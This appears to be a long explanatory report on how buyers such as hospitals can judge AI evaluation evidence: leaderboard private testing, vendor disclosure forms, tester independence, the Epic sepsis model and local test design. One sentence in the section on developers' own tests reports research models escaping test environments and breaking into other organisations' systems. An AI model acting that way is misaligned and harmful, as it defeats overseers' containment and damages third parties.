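Trying several versions is a normal part of development, and if the versions really differ, the customer may get a better model. But the hospital can't tell improvement from luck if it sees only the winning score. It should ask how many versions the vendor tested and how the version on sale performs on new messages.

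### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard based on votes from the public. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores that account for how strong each opponent was. The scores work like chess ratings, so a model 50 points ahead of another should win about 57% of their contests.

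In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Arena let developers test unreleased versions under false names, see the scores and publish only the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found no academic lab that had run such private tests. The abstract of the paper's conference version describes an unnamed developer whose public model took second place after 27 private trials.

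To measure how much this helps, the team entered two identical copies of one model without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The team also simulated choosing the best of many versions, and the paper reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from ten in another.

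Arena disputed much of this in a public response, saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as it had capacity for. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulated gain depends on how widely the researchers chose to spread the scores, and that they confused finding a better model with finding a lucky score. In Arena's simulation, luck added only about 11 points after 50 private tests, and the gain shrank towards zero as new votes came in.

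Arena seems to be right that luck is a small part of the problem. A model with an 11-point lead wins only about 52% of its contests, and new votes correct the score, as new messages did in the hospital example. The overlapping margins of error are a weaker defence, because a developer with many entries can exploit differences that fall within them.

Even if luck plays no part in the scores, a developer that enters 27 versions learns which one Arena's visitors like best. That version may be no better at a hospital's work, and it may not be the one the developer releases. In April 2025, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the public version separately.

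Singh and colleagues also argue that large companies have an advantage because Arena shows their models more often, giving them more visitor requests to learn from. In one experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model, so the gain might not carry over to human voters.

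The two sides disagree less than they seem to about open models' share of Arena's data. Arena rejected a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead. In the paper, fully open-source models have 8.9%, and models that people can download but whose makers disclose less have another 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure.

The critics have a stake too. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, a developer that competes with the companies they criticise, and they disclose that Cohere had models on the leaderboard.

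Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of a model tested before release is preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the Arena and general-release versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. The April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers choose the standing instructions given to a public model during the test, but the current one does not mention this.

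But developers can still test several versions privately, and Arena sends the results only to them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to set a public limit, such as three private versions at a time. Without either change, a buyer who looks up a model can't tell whether it was the developer's only entry or the best of 27.

Arena also earns money from companies that it ranks. According to its *FAQ*, Arena supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses, developers and AI labs. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. The income gives Arena a reason to avoid rules that its customers dislike, though it doesn't show that any ranking is wrong.

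### What vendors write when a city asks

A city can ask a vendor for whatever the vendor hasn't published. The AI FactSheet, a form that US agencies send to vendors, is a good test of how well this works. Kuehnert and colleagues scored the 39 completed forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantial information). They also interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten who worked for public bodies.

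Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, such as handling building permits or spotting neglected property. Sixteen of the 39 forms got full marks for this. Twenty-two got the lowest mark for training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Another ten named the type of data, such as public government web pages, but rarely explained whose records they were or how the vendor had obtained them. Some vendors left the question about their responsible AI strategy blank or gave a broken link.

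Vendors gave just as little detail about performance. Again, 22 forms got the lowest mark for evaluation, and 21 contained no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 listed a measure, such as accuracy, without a number. Other vendors gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city can't tell much from that figure without knowing which questions the vendor asked and how hard they were. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so the city couldn't compare products either.

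Many answers were promotional. One vendor promised to "revolutionize government operations" and another offered "always-available, tireless, and patient support". In response to a question about performance, one vendor said its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90%. That figure may well be useful to a city, but it doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate.

The vendors had reasons for answering this way. The GovAI Coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so a FactSheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One small vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some public staff also preferred to read about benefits. A city finance specialist told the researchers that it didn't matter how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem.

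Publication also made vendors careful. In the United States, people can request many government documents under public records laws, and vendors worried that competitors would get their answers. They were especially reluctant to describe how they instruct or adapt a model, because that often sets their product apart. Small companies also had few lawyers to advise them.

Other vendors were unable to answer, many because they build their products on a model from a company such as OpenAI and have no access to details of its training data. Some suggested adding standard answers for the most common models to the form, which would at least show a city the limits of the vendor's knowledge.

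Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is worth using, as long as cities use it to start a conversation with vendors. For example, one vendor wrote that it dealt with bias through a "mandatory human review process", and a city can ask who does the reviewing, what they look at and how often they overrule the system. A privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it felt safe with the agency and knew the question wasn't a trap. Several vendors also believed openness would win them more government work over time.

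The study measured how much vendors disclosed but didn't check whether their answers were true. The Coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete. The researchers therefore advise the Coalition not to base a quality certificate on the form alone, and they suggest that governments share their experiences with products they have bought. The researchers worked with the Coalition's leaders and volunteered at its meetings, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh about the form.

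Agencies often rely on certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO. These can show that a company follows certain organisational practices, but no comparable certificate shows whether its model is accurate or biased. To check this, an agency needs a test that the vendor didn't run.

### What makes an outside tester independent

A third-party result is more useful if the tester had enough access to the system, didn't depend on a good result for income, was free to publish a bad one and knew the subject. These conditions can conflict, especially access and financial independence.

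Ordinary access is enough to answer many of a hospital's questions. A tester with a normal customer account can measure how many urgent messages a product catches, and the developer can't block publication by withdrawing an invitation. Tests for dangerous abilities often need more access, such as access to versions without safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers often get limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

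A developer that grants special access can refuse it next time, so a tester has a reason to be lenient. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, can't remove this pressure. It also argues that the rules don't cover recent jobs at the developer or pending job offers, and that they let a tester's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman gives the example of an invented tester who once co-owned the company under evaluation, takes money from a charity run by one of the company's investors, and receives a generous job offer halfway through the evaluation. None of this is evidence that anyone has changed a result, but a buyer can't rule it out unless testers disclose such ties.

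The AI Evaluator Forum has asked companies for stronger conditions in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside testers who work inside AI companies. Its more than 100 signatories want these testers to have full editorial control over their findings. They also say that developers shouldn't own or govern the testing organisations, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the results.

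A developer with editorial control can block a report, and so can choose which attempts to publish, as in the example of the ten versions. When third-party results appear in a developer's own document, as those from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra did, the hospital should check whether the tester has also published its own report and whether the two agree.

Competence depends on the subject. A team good at testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon may know little about patient messages. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, is developing a way to score outside testers on both competence and independence. It presented a proposal to 19 organisations in July 2026, described in the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Testers would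 need expertise in the subject and in evaluation, and the developer should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them.

The participants liked the proposal overall but raised concerns and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office published its response in October and said its views might still change. The scheme covers large-scale risks from the most capable models, so a tester with a high score wouldn't necessarily be qualified to judge a hospital's message sorter. A hospital could still ask a tester about the same things.

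Several companies promised outsiders more access in September 2026. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses the next problem, how to make the results useful. Companies may also give less access than they promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this step but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

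#### What testers leave out about themselves

A buyer can judge a tester's independence only if the tester describes its own position. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of what evaluation reports should include. It scores 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive).

| What the report should explain | Average score |
|---|---|
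| What was tested and why | 1.25 |
| How it was tested | 1.15 |
| Who reviewed the work, and how to send corrections | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| What access, time and money they had | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

The reports were weakest on the two items a buyer most needs to judge independence. Only three of the 20, all from developers, gave even minimal information about how the testers were chosen and paid, for an average score of 0.15. The seven reports by outside testers (Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute) all scored zero on this item, although independence is the main reason to prefer their results.

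The scores don't measure how good the tests were. A report could get full marks on review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why. The reports are also nearly two years old or older, and testers may disclose more now. Still, a hospital that relies on a third-party result should ask who paid for it if the report doesn't make this clear.

### Why developers' own tests still matter

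Developers can run tests that nobody else can because they have every version of a model, including those they never release. They can also find faults early enough to fix them before they affect customers. Until recently, outsiders often got only the final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that tests at that stage could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. It concludes that outsiders need the same access as employees, which would benefit Apollo because it is becoming such a tester itself. But its argument also implies that much currently depends on developers' own tests.

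Sometimes only the developer knows that something has gone wrong. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this and points out that outsiders could not have discovered or verified it. A buyer who ignored all developers' reports would know less about these risks.

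Developers also have commercial reasons to test carefully, since a product that fails will lose customers. They tested private versions on Arena partly to find out which one people preferred. A developer's incentives are worst when it decides what to publish, so a first-party result deserves more trust when the developer had little choice about publishing it. For example, a developer can name the test and the version in advance and promise to publish the result, whatever it is.

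Results are also more believable when they make the developer look bad. For example, OpenAI included an unchanged index score in its launch table for GPT-6 Astra.

Technology may reduce the need to trust either the tester or the developer. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of what it calls double-blind evaluations, which use cryptographically secure environments (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Such environments could keep the tester's questions secret from the developer and the developer's model secret from the tester. That would help prevent leaked questions, but the two sides would still have to agree beforehand to publish every result.

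The vendor's own test may be the only available source for the hospital's missing figure on Spanish messages. If the vendor won't say how many versions it tried, the hospital should treat the figure as the best of an unknown number of attempts and leave the requirement marked as unmet.

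## Testing the shortlist locally and after purchase

Published results can cut a long list of models to two or three. But to find out how well a vendor's product, with the vendor's settings, will handle the hospital's messages, the hospital has to test it on them. Local results can fall far below a vendor's figures, as they did for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

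### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites. AUC (short for AUC-ROC) measures how well a model ranks cases, and a score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital and published the results in 2021. The AUC was 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 12% of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the model was "only correct 63% of the time", which is a common misreading of an AUC.

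Epic's calculations were correct. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated each from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and ignored alerts that came after clinicians had acted, when an alert is of little use.

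Michigan's result did not reliably predict how the model would perform at other hospitals either. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a follow-up study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the AUC for each hospital, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The review also shows that outside studies can produce results close to a vendor's figures. Epic reported 0.80 for its model for predicting patients' general deterioration, and outside studies averaged 0.79. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the review mostly covers the company's first-generation models.

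Epic had changed the sepsis model by then (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), and hospitals can tune the second version on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues, again including Singh, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version beat the old one at every site, and its results were broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

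| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Risk score at which an alert must sound to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of those alerts that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The middle row gives the strongest reason to test locally. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert setting of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's setting of 14. All four systems had tuned the model before the study, so the results don't show how it performs without tuning. Epic told the researchers that 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

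### How to run a local test

The hospital should start with a random sample of recent messages, since the ones staff remember will be unusual. It should leave out only messages the product will never receive. Basu and colleagues, for example, removed messages purely about appointments, bills or repeat prescriptions from their study of Medicaid patients. A hospital whose product will receive such messages should keep them, because they can cause false alarms.

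Clinicians then decide which messages are urgent, without seeing the model's answers. In the Medicaid study, three physicians labelled each message separately. The majority decided the label, and a senior physician settled any remaining disagreements. The three agreed well on which messages described a hazard.

A cheaper method is to reuse decisions that staff have already made. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) compared seven language models' urgency ratings with those that physicians at a hospital in Thessaloniki had given 39,375 emergency patients. The best models matched the physicians 61.7% of the time. This approach allows a very large test, but it measures agreement with past decisions, so it can't show whether the model or the physician was right when they disagree.

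The hospital also has to fix its pass mark before it sees any results. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) recommends setting minimums for both sensitivity and specificity. Its example is a study of rules for deciding which children with a sore throat need antibiotics. The goal was to catch 85% of bacterial infections while treating at most 40 children in 100. About 35 in 100 have such an infection, so catching 85% means treating 30 of them. That leaves room for ten unnecessary prescriptions among the other 65 children, so the rule needs a specificity of about 85%.

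The hospital can do the same calculation for its 100,000 messages a year, of which 2,000 are urgent. Suppose it wants to catch 95% of the urgent ones and its nurses can check 20 alerts a day, or 7,300 a year. About 1,900 alerts will be real, which leaves room for at most 5,400 false alarms among the 98,000 routine messages. The model therefore needs a specificity of at least 94.5%.

One of the sore throat rules scored above 85% on both measures, but its margins of error extended below 85%. The study concluded that none of the rules was good enough. Without a pass mark, it could easily have recommended the rule that scored above 85%.

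The next step is to run the exact configuration on offer, with the version, effort setting and safeguards that staff will use. If the vendor wants to adjust the alert threshold, it should do so on a separate set of messages, because tuning the product on the test messages would make the score partly reflect how well it fits those particular messages. Basu and colleagues set their thresholds on 710 separate messages and froze them before the main test.

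#### Errors by group

Someone with clinical knowledge should read every miss, because the average doesn't show whether the misses have something in common. The hospital should also compare results by language, age and any other group named in its requirements. These comparisons are often weak because the groups are small. Only 62 of the 1,679 patients in the Medicaid study were Hispanic. At the study's overall rate, their messages would have included about six hazards. Even if a model caught all six, its true sensitivity for this group could be as low as 61%. A hospital that needs a reliable figure for Spanish messages has to collect more of them.

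A buyer that finds a gap between groups may not be able to close it. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to study systems that predict which students will drop out. Colleges often buy such systems and can't change the model, so the researchers tried six ways of making the results fairer without altering it. These moved errors from one group to another but did not consistently reduce the disparities, and small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. This was a simulation at one college, so other buyers may do better, but it is a good reason to look for gaps before signing, while the hospital can still choose another product or decide to have nurses read certain messages first.

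### How many messages the test needs

Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 95%. Its chance of catching 59 urgent messages in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If a model catches all 59, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 95%. With 58 messages the chance would be just over 5%, so 59 is the minimum.

Since 2% of messages are urgent, the hospital needs about 59 / 0.02 = 2,950 random messages to find 59 urgent ones on average. Nearly half of samples that size would contain fewer than 59, so about 3,600 is safer.

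Unfortunately, a good model will usually fail this test. A model with a true sensitivity of 96% meets the requirement, but its chance of catching all 59 is only 0.96⁵⁹, or about 9%. A larger test can allow a few misses without making it easier for a bad model to pass:

| | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 59 | 234 |
| Misses allowed | 0 | 6 |
| Random messages needed, on average | 2,950 | 11,700 |
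| Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of passing if it is 96% | 9% | 17% |
| Chance of passing if it is 98% | 30% | 81% |
| Chance of passing if it is 99% | 55% | 99% |

The larger test works well for a model that is comfortably above the standard. But the hospital would need roughly 2,700 urgent messages, more than it receives in a year, to give a 96% model an 80% chance of passing. It is better off looking for a model that beats the standard by several points.

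In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) similarly recommend testing a model on data with at least 100 cases of the outcome it predicts, and ideally 200 or more. Many published validation studies are too small, according to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, a 2024 guide to planning them.

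Labelling takes most of the work. If three clinicians each spend a minute on every message, 2,950 messages take about 150 hours in total and 11,700 take 585. The hospital can use the same labels for every model on its shortlist, but it still has to agree data terms with each vendor and set up each product. Few small organisations can do this for more than one or two models.

Some organisations have too few cases to test a model adequately themselves, whatever their budget. A clinic that gets 5,000 messages a year, 100 of them urgent, would need seven months to collect 59 urgent messages and more than two years to collect 234. By then the vendor would probably have replaced the model. This is one of the main arguments for sharing evidence between organisations.

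The clinic should still run a small test. Twenty urgent messages are usually enough to reveal a product that is much worse than its published results, though not to prove that a product is good enough. For example, a model that catches only 80% of urgent messages has about a 1% chance of catching all 20.

### Running in parallel, then monitoring

A product that passes tests on stored messages should next run silently on live ones. Staff work as usual, and the system records its answers without showing them to anyone. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes how researchers in the UK's National Health Service did this with software that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. They used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

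Hiding the answers from clinicians also keeps the test fair. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and taken samples to test for infection. Clinicians who see an alert may do both because of it, which makes the alert look correct. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the four health systems already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care.

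A six-week silent run at the hospital would cover about 11,500 messages, 230 of them urgent, almost as many as in the larger test. It would also reveal technical faults that stored messages might not, such as long delays at busy times. The silent run can't show how nurses will respond to the alerts, so the hospital should begin live use with one team while other staff continue to check every message promptly.

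Hospitals have little guidance for these later stages. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that methods for silent trials vary widely, and it found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models.

When the vendor changes the model, the hospital can run the new version on its stored, labelled messages and review any that the old version caught and the new one missed. The hospital should not share the stored set with the vendor, and it should regularly add recent messages because patients and treatments change.

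The hospital also needs to watch for a decline between versions. If staff eventually read every message, they can record each urgent one that the model left in the ordinary queue. Otherwise a clinician has to check a random sample of the messages that the model didn't flag, which is slow. A model with 96% sensitivity and 90% specificity would miss 80 urgent messages a year among about 88,000 unflagged ones. A clinician who read 100 of these a week would find a miss about every 11 weeks. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the clinician would find one about every two weeks, so it could take a couple of months to be sure something was wrong. A sudden change in the number of daily alerts is a cruder signal, but staff could see it almost immediately.

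### Who tests locally

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI, which produces risk scores as the sepsis model does, say they test it on their own data. ONC, the US government's health IT office, published survey results from 2024 in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). Among hospitals using such models, 82% had tested at least a few for accuracy and 74% for bias. Fewer had tested all or most of their models, with 71% doing so for accuracy and 57% for bias.

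Testing varies greatly with a hospital's resources. These figures appear to count hospitals that tested all or most of their models:

| | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Rural hospitals | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban hospitals | 75% | 61% | 62% |

Money also seems to matter, since an earlier study reported by Healthcare Dive found that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test locally. The true shares of hospitals that test may be lower than the survey suggests, because hospitals reported on themselves and a test of any size counted. About half of the hospitals didn't respond, and 15% of those using predictive AI didn't know whether anyone had tested it for accuracy.

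The figures also don't cover generative AI, which has spread much faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier, and that 42% used it to write messages to patients. A drafted reply is harder to test than an alert because several different replies may be acceptable and a reply can be wrong in many ways.

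Some hospitals adopted generative AI with little practice in testing models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives 2024 figures for hospitals that used predictive models. Among those that did not routinely test them for accuracy or bias or monitor them afterwards, 28% already used generative AI and another 19% planned to within a year. Among those that routinely did all three, 40% used it and another 40% planned to.

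### Do local tests make shared reports unnecessary?

Standard reports may seem like wasted effort if every buyer has to test locally anyway, and the Epic case partly supports this objection. Epic's published figures misled hospitals about how useful the first version would be, and a local test exposed the problem. A hospital should trust its own test over a published score when the two conflict, provided the test was large and careful.

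But a hospital can't test every model on the market, and the more weak models it tests, the more likely it is that one passes by luck. Suppose it tested ten models, each on a different sample, and all ten had a sensitivity just under 95%. Each would have about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. Using the same messages for all ten would reduce this chance but not remove it. A shortlist based on other organisations' results leaves fewer weak models that could pass by luck.

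Shared reports also help a hospital decide what to test. If other buyers have found that a product does badly on messages in Spanish, the hospital can collect more of them before testing. Otherwise, it might test the product on 59 urgent messages, only two or three of them in Spanish, and miss the problem.

Local tests are also more useful when organisations publish them. The second Epic model did better at Emory and MetroHealth, the two health systems that included community or safety-net hospitals, than at the two large academic centres, where patients tended to have more complicated illnesses. A community hospital that can't afford a large test could reasonably give more weight to the Emory and MetroHealth results, but it would still need some of its own patients' records to choose the alert setting.

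## What a single reporting place would have to contain

A community hospital can learn from Emory's test of the sepsis model only if it can find the results and see which version Emory tested, on which patients and with which alert setting. A single reporting place would record these facts in the same form for many systems. Several groups have built or proposed parts of one, mostly starting from what researchers need to interpret or rerun a test, but buyers need that information and much more.

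### The fields

| What the buyer needs to know | What the record should contain | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the product on offer? | Exact system and version, with its settings and safeguards | One name can cover several systems |
| Is it meant for this job? | Intended uses and excluded uses | A system that ranks messages well may be unsafe if it also closes them |
| What does the score show? | What the test measures, and its main limit | A benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents |
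| Would it do as well here? | Test conditions, including where the cases came from | Different patients or settings can change the result |
| How does it fail, and how often? | Counts of each type of error, margins of error, and results by group and on repeated tries | An average hides all of these |
| Can the buyer trust the tester? | Who ran the test, who paid, and what the tester withheld | Most testers have something to gain |
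| Which other scores can go beside this one? | A list of valid comparisons | Buyers can rarely work this out themselves |
| What has already gone wrong? | Known failures, in tests and in use | The buyer can look for them in its own test |
| Is the result still current? | Date of the test, later changes and an expiry date | Vendors update products without renaming them |
| Can anyone check it? | A link to item-level results, or to counts if the cases are private | Averages can't be rechecked |

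The list of valid comparisons would probably save buyers the most work. A tester knows which other systems took the same test under the same conditions and can name them, while a buyer has to work this out from test settings, which are usually missing.

Expiry dates are the least familiar item. A result should expire when the vendor changes the system, and otherwise after a fixed period, since patients and treatments change too. Evaluation Cards has a field that shows whether a model or benchmark is current, out of use or replaced, but filling it in is voluntary for developers, and in June 2026 it was empty for every benchmark.

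Each field also needs a fixed way to explain why it is blank. The cards by Dhar and colleagues used "N.A", which did not give the reason. A tester filling in the form knows the reason and can choose "not tested", "not disclosed" or "not applicable". The form also needs "not found", for people who copy scores from a leaderboard and don't know why one is missing.

### A record for Model B

Suppose a group of hospitals has tested Model B, which has 96% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the message-sorting example. Everything in this record is invented.

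| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model B, version of 3 August 2026, in the vendor's message sorter; medium effort; safeguards on |
| Intended use | Moving urgent messages to the top of a nurse's inbox |
| Excluded use | Answering or closing messages without a nurse |
| What the test measures | Agreement with three physicians on which messages are urgent |
| Main limit | All the messages came from clinics for adults |
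| Conditions | One message at a time, without earlier conversation; vendor's standard alert threshold; output limit not disclosed |
| Urgent messages | Caught 480 of 500 (96%, margin 94% to 97%) |
| Routine messages | Correctly left 4,500 of 5,000 (90%, margin 89% to 91%) |
| Urgent messages by group | English: caught 427 of 440. Spanish: caught 53 of 60. About children: not tested |
| Consistency | Not tested |
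| Tester | A regional hospital group that the vendor does not own |
| Who paid | Not disclosed |
| Withheld | The messages, which contain patient data |
| Valid comparisons | Model A, on the same messages. Not the vendor's own 2025 score |
| Known failures | In nine of the 20 misses, the urgent symptom came in the last sentence |
| Date and expiry | Tested in August 2026. Expires when the vendor changes the model, or in August 2027 |
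| Item-level results | Not disclosed |

The hospital can use the group results to recalculate the average for its own patients. In this test, 12% of the urgent messages were in Spanish. If a third of the hospital's urgent messages are in Spanish, Model B's expected sensitivity falls from 96% to about 94%, and it would miss about 117 urgent messages a year instead of 80. The margin of error for its sensitivity in Spanish runs from 78% to 94%. A hospital that requires 95% in each language can therefore decide, before labelling any of its own messages, to drop Model B or have nurses read the Spanish messages first.

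Counts also let the hospital check a misleading percentage. Model B raised 980 alerts in the test and 480 were correct, so the vendor could truthfully advertise that 49% of its alerts are correct. But the test included far more urgent messages than usual, 500 in 5,500. At a hospital where 2% of messages are urgent, only about 16% of the alerts would be correct. A buyer can work this out from the counts, but not from the 49% alone.

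The hospital also has a more practical need for the missing item-level results, because Model B would raise about 32 alerts a day and the nurses can check only 20. If the item-level file included the model's risk score for each message, the hospital could calculate how high to set the alert threshold to get 20 alerts a day, and how many more urgent messages the model would then miss. Without the file, it has to ask the hospital group for that calculation or run its own test.

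### How Every Eval Ever stores a result

Every Eval Ever keeps each test run in a structured file that software can read. Batzner and colleagues divide the contents into five blocks.

The first block describes the source of each result. It records whether the result was copied from a paper or leaderboard or came directly from a test run, and whether the tester was the developer or an outsider. It has no field for who paid for the test. The organisation it lists is the one that supplied the data, which may not have run the test. For example, about 71% of the runs in the database list alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, which presumably collected most of those results from papers.

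The second block identifies the model and whether the tester used it through a company's online service or ran it on their own machines. The third holds the settings, such as temperature. Unknown settings are left out rather than filled in with assumed defaults.

The fourth block holds the scores, with an explanation of how to read each one. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. The block has to state whether higher or lower is better, and it can also give the scale and the margin of error. It can store numbers or ratings such as low, medium and high.

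The fifth block is an optional companion file of results for each question. It can hold the prompt, the model's answer, the correct answer, the score and the time taken. For an agent, it can also hold every step and every use of a tool. Each question also gets a fingerprint, a code that software calculates from the question's text and correct answer. Fingerprints are needed because different questions can have the same number. In the team's rerun of the product-listings benchmark, the numbers matched for all 1,000 questions, and the team could tell only from the fingerprints that the questions were different.

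Much of the information a buyer needs is optional. A valid record must name the model, the data supplier and the test, and include a score, but it can omit the margin of error. It can also omit the date of the test, because the only compulsory date is the day someone created the record. A hospital could see a record dated 2026 and not realise that the test took place in 2024.

The format is deliberately lenient because a stricter one would have excluded most existing results and left the database nearly empty. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design, and about 110 more commented informally. A field was included only if at least one existing framework or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for understanding or reusing a score, and others could be expected to supply it. This rule favours current reporting habits, so facts that testers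 seldom publish, such as who paid them, are unlikely to qualify even if buyers badly want them. Testers can put these facts in a free-form section for additional details, but few buyers will think to look there.

Software converts the logs of three common harnesses into the format, so testers who use those harnesses don't have to retype anything. A second program checks each new file for missing fields, wrong data types and likely duplicates, but it can't verify that the scores are correct.

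Sharing results this way could save money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating every run in the database would cost about $4,000 to $370,000, depending mainly on the price of the models. They assume 1,000 short questions per test and leave out the cost of agents and human graders, so the real cost would be much higher.

### How Evaluation Cards organises the results

Evaluation Cards combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and with public catalogues of models. It files each score under five levels, which would suit the invented hospital test as well as a mathematics benchmark:

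| Level | A published score for GPT-5 | The invented test of Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Family (related benchmarks) | MATH | Patient messages |
| Composite (a named collection) | Artificial Analysis | None |
| Benchmark | MATH-500 | The hospital group's test |
| Split (a part of the benchmark) | Advanced mathematics | Messages in Spanish |
| Metric | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
| Score | 99.4% | 88% |

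The levels prevent two common mistakes. A reader who sees only "Model B, patient messages, 88%" might compare that figure with another model's score in English or its specificity. The levels also keep averages separate from the scores behind them, so that no score counts twice. One record from HELM, Stanford's harness, contains five benchmark scores for GPT-4o and their mean, 63.4%. Evaluation Cards files the five scores separately and leaves the mean out of its overall rankings.

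A hospital would have trouble finding medical tests, though. Reuel and colleagues sort benchmarks into 18 categories, which include law, finance and mathematics but not health or public services. A language model assigned the categories from the benchmarks' names alone, and people then checked its choices. The model had put JudgeBench, which tests how well models grade answers, under law, and a set of pathology questions under common sense.

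#### Matching names

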